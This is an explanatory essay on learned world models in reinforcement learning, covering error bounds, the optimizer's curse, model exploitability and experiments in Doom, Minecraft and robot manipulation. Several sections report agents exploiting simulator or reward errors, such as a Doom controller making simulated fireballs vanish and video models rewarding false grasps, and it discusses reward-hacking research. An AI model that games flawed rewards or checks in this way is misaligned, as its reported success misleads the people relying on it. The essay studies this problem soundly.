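- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.
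- V and V̂ are the policy's value in reality and in the model, meaning the expected total of its discounted rewards from s.
- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for one step, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities. For each state and policy, one adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states.

The common form of the lemma is

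|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly but always gives 1% of the probability to the wrong next states. Moving 1% from one state to another changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, so ε_T is 0.02. With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The formula allows a value error of 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.0001) = 99. The guarantee therefore rules out almost no error, since a policy worth 100 in the model could be worth 1 in reality.

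Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this form overcounts. Its usual proof allows the model to misplace a fresh 1% of the total probability at every step, so that after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it and still goes on misplacing more. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least 99% of the previous overlap, which leaves at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. That is about half after 69 steps, and it never reaches zero. Their bound is

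|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same example, this gives 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.75. Nobody can lower this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Applied to the shop, their case is a robot that earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. It never falls in the model, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, after which it stays down and earns nothing. The policy is worth 100 in the model and 50.25 in reality.

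The bound applies to the error in a single policy's estimated value. If a developer picks the policy that scores best in the model, the bound on the loss is twice as large, because the model's estimates may be too high for that policy and too low for the one that is really best. In this example, the bound on the loss is 99.5 points out of 100. The bound is much tighter for shorter tasks. Lobel and Parr's version for a fixed number of undiscounted steps allows an error of about 1.8 points out of 20 on a 20-step task, compared with about 37 out of 100 on a 100-step task.

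### What a worst-case bound leaves open

The model's actual error can be far smaller than the bound of 49.75, which assumes that errors all push the same way and that their effects never wear off. If the robot drifts off course and steers back, most of the predicted and real score will still agree. An error about the print on a yoghurt label counts towards ε_T but has no effect on deliveries. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task in which a two-link arm swings itself upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. The result shows that small gaps can happen, but not how common they are, because it covers only one task, in which the planner can quickly correct a mistake.

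The lemma can also be too reassuring, because ε_T is the largest error over all states, including those missing from the log. A developer who measures an average error of 1% on held-out recordings has not shown that ε_T is 0.02, since the error could be far higher in some part of the shop. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a game in which random play ends early while competent play runs to the move limit. A test on random play would rarely reach the later positions, where a rule the model has wrong could decide the result.

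The lemma can also fail to give any guarantee about physical positions, even when the model's prediction is excellent. If the robot stops at one exact point and the model predicts a point 1 mm away, the two distributions don't overlap, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. Bounds based on distance, like the one with L above, avoid this problem but need a limit on how strongly the world magnifies small differences. That limit can be very large when a small difference in position determines whether the robot clips a trolley.

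### Why a search favours overrated plans

Both bounds assume a fixed policy, but a planner chooses its policy by searching for high predicted returns. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and each predicted return carries independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction for any plan picked in advance is unbiased, but the plan with the highest prediction is overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 3.9.

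*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decision-makers who rank options by estimated value. In the paper's example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options have the same true value, and the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. A 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler revised some of the paper's other figures but kept the conclusion that this shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

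A plan can fall short of its predicted value without the planner losing anything by choosing it. When all the plans are equally good, picking the one with the highest prediction does no harm. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan looks 3.5 points better than a typical plan but is on average only 1.8 points better. The search still helps, though less than it appears to, and the best available plan is on average 2.5 points better than typical. Real models also make correlated errors. A model that assumes too much grip everywhere will overrate many fast plans together, which changes the ranking only between fast plans and slow ones.

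The effect is more damaging when the model is much less certain about some plans than others. Suppose 90 familiar plans have a true value of 1 and noise of only 0.1, while ten unfamiliar plans have a true value of 0 and noise of 3. The best familiar plan will look worth about 1.25. At least one unfamiliar plan will look better than that about 98% of the time, so the planner will nearly always pick a plan that is actually worse. The unfamiliar plans are the ones whose actions rarely appear in the log, and a more thorough search only finds more of them.

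The harm a model's errors cause also depends on the search method. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that methods which follow the model's gradients, adjusting the policy in whatever direction the model predicts will raise the score, can be very efficient but are more vulnerable to the model's errors. It concludes that a world model's value can only be judged together with the learning method that uses it.

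### When a model reverses two policies

Overrating leads to a wrong choice when it reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, takes this reversal as its definition of model exploitation. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

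J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

This is broader than the usual meaning, because such a pair only has to exist. No planner has to find it.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, meaning that some policy's action probabilities can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. It also requires that some policies differ in value, both in reality and in the model. On such a set, a model either matches the true ranking of all the policies or reverses at least one pair. This rules out a coarse but safe model that assigns some policies equal value when one is really better but never puts two in the wrong order. Since a slight error is usually enough to spoil a perfect ranking of infinitely many policies, the paper calls exploitation essentially unavoidable.

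Imagine the policies as points on a map, where the real score rises fastest to the north and the predicted score rises fastest to the north-east. A small step west-north-west then improves the real score but worsens the predicted one. The policies before and after that step form a reversed pair, because the two scores rank them in opposite orders. Avoiding such pairs would require the two directions to agree everywhere, and the paper proves that if they agree throughout even a small region, the two rankings must be identical on the whole set.

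The theorem still holds when the choice is restricted to sensible policies, whether these are all the policies whose real score is within a fixed distance of the best, however small, or policies that are nearly deterministic.

*Reward hacking* is the corresponding problem when the environment is right but the reward function used in training ranks two policies in the opposite order from the intended reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had already proved the same kind of result for rewards on sets of policies that contain an open subset. The paper also proved that for any finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, there is a simplified reward that ties some policies the true reward ranks apart but reverses no pair.

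The Edinburgh and Stanford researchers show that this second result has no direct equivalent for world models. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, but it depends on products of transition probabilities over many steps. Their counterexample has three policies: the first always takes the rewarded action, the second takes it in only one of the two states, and the third never takes it. The policies rank in that order, from best to worst, whatever the transition probabilities are.

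No coarse but safe model exists in that example because every model ranks the three policies correctly. The counterexample therefore disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that choosing among a few policies is dangerous. If a developer compares five finished policies whose real values differ by at least 2 points, any model that is wrong by less than 1 point on each will rank all five correctly. The theorem about open sets matters more for training, where an algorithm can adjust a policy continuously.

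### How large a reversal matters

A model that ranks two policies in the wrong order is exploitable by the definition above, even if their real values differ by only a millionth of a point and the mistake is harmless. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a reward-hacking paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls the corresponding condition for rewards "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges a similar limitation and offers a relaxed definition, under which a model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies where one is better by more than ε in reality, but the other is better by more than ε according to the model.

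The researchers then use Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate a *safe horizon*. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states, which is half of ε_T. The planner's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that carry much weight. The model can't be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

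With a one-step error of 1% and a tolerance of 1 point, the effective horizon H can be at most (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which limits the discount factor to about 0.909 and the highest possible value to 11 points. A planner with a discount of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100, far beyond that limit. To get the same one-point guarantee, the developer would have to cut the one-step error to about 0.01%, because the allowable error shrinks roughly with the square of the horizon.

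A simple case in the paper proves that the limit is exact. In reality, one action is safe and the other has a 1% chance per step of ending all future reward. The model swaps the two actions. At a horizon of 11, the true value is 11 for the safe policy and 10 for the risky one, but the model predicts 10 for the safe policy and 11 for the risky one.

Actual reversals may be much smaller than the researchers' bound. They compared it with the largest reversal in a three-state environment where the highest possible value was 10. Each policy chose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state.

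| One-step error (δ) | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0 | 5.58 |
| 64% | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 81% | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with an 81% error did far less harm than the one with a 64% error, so in this small example the size of the one-step error was a poor guide to the size of the reversal. These examples don't show how often large reversals occur, particularly because the researchers found the two exploitable models by searching for them.

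The right tolerance depends on how the developer scores rare disasters. Suppose a trip earns 1 point if the robot hits nobody and 0 otherwise. A policy that hits a customer once in 250 trips scores only 0.002 less than one that does so once in 500, so a doubling of collisions would count as negligible under a tolerance of 0.01. Suppose instead that a collision subtracts 1,000 points and an ordinary step earns between 0 and 1. Rewards then span about 1,000 points, so a tolerance of 1 point corresponds to about 0.001 in the formula. With a one-step error of 1%, the safe horizon drops to about 1.1 steps, so scoring collisions realistically leaves almost no room to plan within the guarantee.

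### Defences and what they cost

A common defence is to keep rollouts short so that errors have little time to compound. The training program takes a real state from the log, uses the model to predict a few steps, then starts again from another real state. The policy still needs to account for rewards beyond the last step, so the program adds a learned estimate of the final state's value.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a serious flaw in this arrangement. The program updates a state's value from the reward for the next step plus the estimated value of the state that follows. Some states are reachable only on the last step of a rollout, so the program uses their estimated values to update other states but never corrects those estimates. If one of them is too high, the policy learns to steer toward that state,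 and the error spreads to the values of other states. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics, existing methods failed completely on most tasks, although a perfect model should have helped. The predicted rewards stayed below 10, but would have had to reach about 100 million to explain the inflated values. Sims and colleagues got better results by making the value estimates pessimistic.

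*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, using longer rollouts. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate at the end of a rollout has 95% of its full weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. The method routinely plans 64 to 512 steps ahead and ends a rollout early if it reaches a state where the model seems unreliable. On 33 benchmark datasets it performed about as well as leading cautious methods, with the best results yet on seven. These results are consistent with a safe horizon of 11 steps, because that limit allows for the worst possible errors in every state. However, using such long rollouts makes the method depend on recognising unreliable predictions.

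The usual way to recognise situations with little data is to train an *ensemble*, several models that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is sparse, because there they depend largely on the random starting parameters. The program therefore uses the spread of the predictions to measure its uncertainty. In a simple test by Ni and colleagues, the training data covered only one of two slot-machine arms, and the spread was about ten times larger for the other arm.

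An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training. Disagreement among its models reveals a shortage of data, but it can't reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by confounding. In the earlier example of the car and the parked vans, all the models would learn the same misleading link between braking and pedestrians, so they would agree closely and all be wrong.

Once a program has a measure of uncertainty, it can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the models' predictions differ. This counteracts the pull towards unfamiliar plans, but it also penalises the good ones. In Ni and colleagues' test on a two-armed slot machine, the known arm paid out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty always chose that arm, even when the other one paid more. Their unpenalised policy tried the unknown arm briefly and kept whichever did better, losing slightly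 when the unknown arm was worse. A few wasted pulls do little harm, but a robot that tries an unrecorded manoeuvre among customers may injure someone. The penalty is therefore most justified where unfamiliar actions are dangerous, which is also where it most restricts adaptation.

Developers can also try to repair the model where it is uncertain. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing people two imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because viewers asked which sequence does the task better might choose one where the agent cuts through a wall. In tests on a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons aimed at uncertain regions raised the models' accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. But each comparison carries little information, and learning from scratch took about a million of them to match 1,000 recorded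 transitions. The judgments also came from a program with access to the true dynamics rather than from people, who would probably notice a robot passing through a wall but not a floor with slightly too much grip.

Another approach is to train the model to get values right, even if it is wrong about many other things. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed the *value equivalence principle* in 2020. It counts a model as equivalent to reality if both give the same result in every value update for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Each update adds the next reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states. Suppose a command takes the robot to either the dairy shelves or the freezer, and both are ten seconds from the counter. A model that confuses the two still gives the correct delivery time, so it can use its capacity for differences that affect deliveries. But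 the guarantee covers only the chosen policies and value functions. If the manager then asks the robot to restock the freezer, the robot needs a model that can tell the freezer from the dairy shelves.

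## Experiments with agents that learn inside a learned simulation

An agent that trains entirely inside a learned model has ample opportunity to exploit the model's errors. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained such an agent for a scene from the video game Doom and published its scores in both the simulation and the game. Their paper, *World Models*, suggests that the danger of exploitation may be why many earlier researchers built learned models of games but never fully replaced the games with them.

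### Dodging simulated fireballs

In the scene, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 attempts.

The agent has three components. A vision network, V, compresses each frame into 64 numbers. A memory network, M, uses these numbers, the latest action and its own running summary of the past to predict a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and the chance that the player dies. A controller, C, turns the current numbers and M's summary into an action. V has about 4.4 million parameters and M about 1.7 million, but C has only 1,088. That is few enough to train C with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds the next generation from those that keep the player alive longest.

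Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random. They used the frames to train a vision model (V), which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the sequences to train a memory model (M), which predicts the next numbers. They trained the controller (C), which chooses the agent's actions, only in games simulated by M, using these numbers instead of images, and then ran it in the real game.

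In early trials, C learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. Even when a fireball began to form, C could make it disappear with particular movements. This doesn't work in Doom, but M had learned only from random play and was unreliable in the situations that C's deliberate movements produced. Unlike a human player, C also received M's internal summary, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory as well as the screen. C could therefore learn which movements pushed that summary towards a future without fireballs.

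To address this, the researchers made the simulation more random. M predicts a mixture of possible continuations, such as one in which a monster stays still and another in which it shoots. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the program samples the less likely ones. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested the controllers in the game.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the game |
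|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was almost perfect in the simulation but slightly worse than random play in Doom. This failure differs from the one in the early trials. At such a low temperature, the program never samples a continuation in which a monster shoots, whatever the controller does, so the controller never learns to dodge.

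Raising the temperature brings the shots back. It also stops the controller from relying on tricks that need a precise series of movements, because each step now includes an element of chance it can't control. But the simulation becomes less realistic, with fireballs following more erratic paths than in Doom and the agent sometimes dying for no apparent reason. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, luck played such a large part that the game score fell to 753, although the results also varied less.

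The simulation scores don't show that 1.15 is the best setting. The researchers could find this out only by testing the controllers in Doom, so the method still depended on the real game even though C never trained there. But the simulation didn't have to be accurate in every respect. C learned to survive by training in it, even though the simulation couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room, presumably because dodging depends more on where the fireballs are.

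The experiment tested whether a skill learned in the simulation would transfer to the original game. It didn't test adaptation to a new task or place, since the room, the monsters and the goal were the same as in the recordings. Only the agent's movements differed, because they were random in the recordings and chosen by C in the test. Recordings of random movements were enough because the task is simple. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly returning the agent to the real environment, recording what happens and retraining the model.

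### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Later researchers mostly kept the agent closer to reality. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, describe successors that limited the effect of the simulation's errors by shortening rollouts or training the policy more cautiously. Finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game that generates a new world each time, became a popular test for the field. An experienced human takes about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer, an agent that learned to do it without human data. However, Dreamer learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps, which would be impractical and often dangerous for a robot.

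In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set a later version, Dreamer 4, the same challenge with only recordings to learn from. The recordings cover 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and include video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of game events. The world model first learns to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The same network then learns to imitate the contractors on 20 tasks and to predict rewards. Finally, the policy practises by reinforcement learning on imagined continuations of recorded moments.

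Several features of the design make the simulation less likely to overstate how well the policy performs. The algorithm penalises the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy of the imitator, which keeps it near behaviour that the recordings cover. The world model also receives no information about which task the agent is attempting. Contractors looking for iron often find it, so a model given the task might predict iron whatever the agent did. To avoid optimistic rollouts, Hafner and colleagues also train the model's predictions on an even sample of the recordings, although they give the policy extra clips of successful play.

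Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, each starting in a randomly generated world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. This is far from human performance, but no earlier agent had found a diamond by learning only from recordings.

For comparison, Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text, to imitate the same contractors. Gemma made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT, an OpenAI agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos with inferred actions, made sticks in 53% and rarely got further. VPT takes no instructions about which item to pursue, so Gemma is the fairer comparison. The best evidence that imagined practice helps is that Dreamer 4 succeeded more often and reached each item sooner than the version that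 had the same data and network but had only learned to imitate.

The test used new worlds but kept the same game rules and tasks. A fixed sequence of prompts led the agent from one item to the next, so it didn't work out for itself how to get a diamond. The simulation never had to stay accurate for a whole expedition. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds of play, and the policy's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds.

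Under the safe-horizon formula in the previous section, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of one point, even 333 steps would require the model to misplace less than about 0.001% of the probability at each step. A video generator is very unlikely to be that accurate. The improvement from imagined practice is therefore good evidence that a model's errors can do much less harm than the worst case allows, at least when the policy stays close to recorded behaviour.

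Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the simulation to test whether it responded correctly to deliberate actions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but only five in the best competing model, Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built, which Hafner and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of the game's mechanics. The error also resembles the confusion in the braking example, since people who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, but placing a block doesn't make a building appear.

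### Getting by with few recorded actions

Hafner and colleagues tested how much video with known actions the world model needs. They trained versions of it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only part of it, then compared each version's 16-step predictions with recordings held back from training. They scored the versions on a scale where 0% matches a model trained without actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%.

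They also tested a real change of environment. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the ordinary Overworld and contain different blocks and items. The model saw video of all three but received actions only for the Overworld. It still scored 76% and 80% in the other two dimensions, so what it had learned about the controls partly carried over to places it had seen only in video. It needed that video, because an earlier version trained without any Nether footage predicted the Nether poorly. This part of the study also measured only how accurately the model predicted recorded play, and did not test an agent acting in the Nether.

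*V-JEPA 2* (2025) takes the same approach to physical robots. A predictor of the JEPA type first trained on more than a million hours of internet video with no action data. It then learned how a robot arm's movements change the scene from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings.

The finished system plans with the model instead of using a policy trained in imagination. A user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for movements that the model predicts will produce it. The developers installed the system on Franka robot arms in two labs, where it picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. The survey *World Models* notes that it received no training or rewards for these specific tasks. Proponents promise agents that can take on a new task on the spot, and this system comes closer to that than the Doom or Minecraft agents did. It was also tested on real arms. However,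 picking up an object and moving it is a short task, and a planner can correct its predictions between movements.

### How an imagined attempt produces a false success

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train VLAs to imitate human demonstrations and would like to improve them further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, so several groups have tried to replace the real robot with a video model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator good enough to rank finished policies may still be unsafe for training, because a policy in training can exploit the simulator's errors.

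*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens. For example, a robot arm may close its gripper just beside a banana. In reality the banana stays where it is, but a video model that has drifted slightly may generate a plausible video in which the banana rises with the gripper and lands on a plate. A second network then correctly classifies the generated frame as showing a banana on a plate and gives a reward of 1, even though the attempt would have failed on a real robot.

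WoVR's learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the problem worse. It runs a group of imagined attempts and makes the actions in the above-average ones more likely. If the simulation wrongly shows a faulty grasp succeeding while the other attempts fail realistically, the algorithm reinforces that grasp. The policy then tries it more often, and each new false success reinforces it further.

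Jiang and colleagues first try to reduce drift in the video itself. Their simulator is a version of Wan, a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, modified to respond to the robot's movements instead of a text prompt. It generates eight frames at a time, then continues from its own output. At every step it also receives the first real frame of the episode, which helps keep the background and layout stable. When they removed this frame, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images (FID, where lower is better) rose from 37 to 74 over 512 frames. They also add a little noise to the recent frames during training, so the model learns to continue from imperfect images like those it will later produce.

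WoVR also starts some rollouts from real recorded images taken just before the point where the policy tends to fail. The researchers choose one such point for each task. If the gripper reaches the banana at frame 200, a simulation that starts at the beginning has to generate 25 batches of frames before the grasp, each building on the errors of the last. A simulation that starts just before the grasp has to predict only the grasp and what follows, while the scene is still accurate. Unlike the short rollouts in the previous section, these rollouts continue until the task is resolved, so training doesn't depend on an estimated value for an arbitrary last state.

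### Updating the model as the policy improves

Training also widens the gap in coverage, because the policy moves away from the original robot data as it improves. Jiang and colleagues saw this effect in their training curves, where the success rate in imagination kept rising while the rate in tests outside the learned model lagged behind.

Their solution is a simple version of the loop Ha and Schmidhuber proposed. They collect 1,500 attempts by the original policy, train the simulator on them and improve the policy in imagination. They then collect 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrain the simulator on those as well and continue. After the update, the imagined success rate tracks the test results more closely.

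The researchers tested whether the benefit came from better-matched data or just more data by comparing several versions on two groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation. Without the update, the policy succeeded in 75.8% of attempts. Adding another 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised the success rate only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The choice of starting points mattered less, since the success rate was still 79.7% with the update but without starts near decisive moments.

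Jiang and colleagues also compared WoVR's average success rate with those of two alternatives. One applies GRPO directly in the test environment, with the same budget of 2,500 attempts for each group of tasks. The other, WMPO, is an earlier method that trains agents in a learned video model without WoVR's protections.

| Test | Before practice | GRPO without a learned model | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
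| LIBERO, policy trained on one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 44.6% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO, policy trained on all demonstrations | 88.1% | 89.7% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| Franka arm | 51.1% | not tested | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper arm | 15.5% | not tested | 18.9% | 28.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for using a learned simulation. When attempts were limited, training a simulator on them and practising there worked much better than training the policy on them directly. Even on LIBERO's longest tasks, where WMPO had brought no improvement, WoVR raised the success rate from 13.8% to 35.8%. However, LIBERO is itself an engineered simulator, so a test there is independent of the learned video model but doesn't involve a physical robot.

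The last two rows do come from physical robots, with three tasks on each arm and 30 attempts per task. On the Franka arm, successes rose from 46 out of 90 to 72. The largest improvement was in putting a banana on a plate, which rose from 11 out of 30 to 26. On the Piper, which has noisier sensing and less precise control, the total rose from 14 to 26. Results for single tasks are less certain. Towel folding, for example, went from three successes to six, which could easily be chance. The method also raised the success rate of a different VLA on the Piper from 34.4% to 56.7%.

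These are substantial improvements, and they carried over to real arms. But the researchers tested the robots on the same tasks the robots had practised in simulation, and the simulator was trained on recordings of those tasks. The experiments show that imagined practice can make a policy more reliable at familiar work, but not whether it helps with a new task or in an unfamiliar kitchen. Jiang and colleagues say that longer tasks and robots that move around remain largely unexplored, and that they can't put a limit on how far a policy trained in imagination falls short of the best real one.

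### Discounting doubtful successes

Another remedy is to leave the simulator unchanged and trust it less when its output looks wrong. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from WoVR's simulator and add a network that estimates how unreliable each eight-frame clip is. To train the network, they run recorded actions through the simulator and compare the generated video with the camera's recording on objects and appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During imagined practice there is no recording, so the network has to estimate unreliability from the generated clip, the actions and the earlier images.

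The estimated score H runs from 0 for a reliable clip to 1 for a completely unreliable one. The program then replaces the reward R with

R̂ = (1 − αH) R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a success in a clip with a score of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

The detector works quite well. People labelled 50 clips and judged 18 to be hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one sound one, the detector would give the hallucinated clip the worse score about 94% of the time (margin of error 86% to 99%). A detector based on image quality alone would be right only 31% of the time, worse than chance, because the sharper clips in this sample were more often the hallucinated ones.

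However, the penalty has no effect when a false success is the only success in its group. An imagined failure gets a reward of 0, while a false success keeps at least 70% of its reward when α is 0.3. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight is a false success and the other seven fail, the result for the false success is about 2.5 whether its reward was 1 or 0.7. This matters most early in training or on hard tasks, when successes are rare and a false one has the most influence. Subtracting a penalty from the reward could instead put a doubtful success below an ordinary failure.

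Chen and colleagues tested the method on three groups of LIBERO tasks, with one demonstration per task. They compared it with a version of WoVR whose simulator stays fixed after initial training. Their method uses the same fixed simulator, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

| LIBERO tasks | Before practice | Fixed simulator, no penalty | Fixed simulator with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
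| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Almost all of the average improvement comes from the Spatial tasks, and the penalty slightly hurt performance on the Goal tasks. Chen and colleagues report that a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised the Goal result to 66.2%. They say in one place that they chose α separately for each group and in another that they fixed it at 0.3, and the Goal figure in the table matches the fixed value. Choosing α separately would require tests outside the learned simulation, just as Ha and Schmidhuber needed tests in Doom itself to choose the temperature.

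On the Object tasks, the success rate without the penalty reached 54.2% after 120 training steps, then fell to 49.6% after 200. With the penalty, it hardly changed, going from 52.8% to 52.2%. The penalty may prevent the policy from learning the simulator's mistakes, which would explain the decline without it, but a change of a few percentage points between two moments in training is weak evidence.

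The two papers also report considerably different results for the same methods. On the Object tasks, both start from a policy that succeeds about 36% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report 65.4% for WMPO and 76.2% for WoVR without the simulator update, while Chen and colleagues report 48.0% and 49.6%. Chen and colleagues stopped all training after 200 steps, which may explain part of the gap. These differences are much larger than the penalty's average advantage of 2.8 points, so it is too early to say how much the method adds to a fully trained system.

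On a physical G1 robot, Chen and colleagues gave each policy 20 attempts at putting a tissue in a box and 20 at hanging headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 of the 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. The ranking matches the benchmark, but HaWMPO's five extra successes over the original policy could well be luck, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. As with WoVR, these trials measured reliability at tasks the system had already practised.

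## Experiments that test whether accurate predictions come from a correct picture of the world

An AI system can successfully practice a familiar task in a simulation that is accurate about little beyond that task. Whether the simulation stays accurate when conditions change depends on how it makes its predictions, and a low prediction error is surprisingly weak evidence of how it makes them.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy game to show that a model can almost always predict a legal move without tracking the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that a full column takes no more discs. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions. The paper proves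 that a model with exactly the right set of next moves in every position has recovered the rules, but a model that is only nearly right may have recovered none of them.

A better test uses sequences of several moves. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, if two positions have different futures, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

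### A route-finder without a coherent map

The main experiment applies this idea to Manhattan. New York's taxi records contain pickup and drop-off points but not the streets in between, so Vafa and colleagues calculated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. They made three training sets. The first had the shortest route for each ride, 2.9 million routes in total. The second had 31 million shortest routes, calculated with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and the third had 91 million random walks. On each set, the researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next compass direction from the origin, the destination and the directions so far, without ever giving it the map.

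The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then ran two stricter tests.

The same-place test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination, so the same onward turns are possible after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route. The network failed if it gave any turn in them a probability of 1% or less after the other route. The different-places test uses short sequences of turns that are possible from one intersection but not from another, and measures how often the network allows them only where they are possible.

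| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same-place test | Different-places test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% |

Some of these failures are weaker evidence of a wrong map than they seem. A network trained on shortest routes learns to give legal but roundabout turns a low probability, which can lower its score on the different-places test. This doesn't explain failures on the same-place test, because the shortest way onward is the same however the car arrived. The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, the network trained on random routes scored 79% and 97% on the two tests. With a threshold of 0.0001%, it scored 99% on the same-place test but only 11% on the other, because nearly every turn then passed the threshold.

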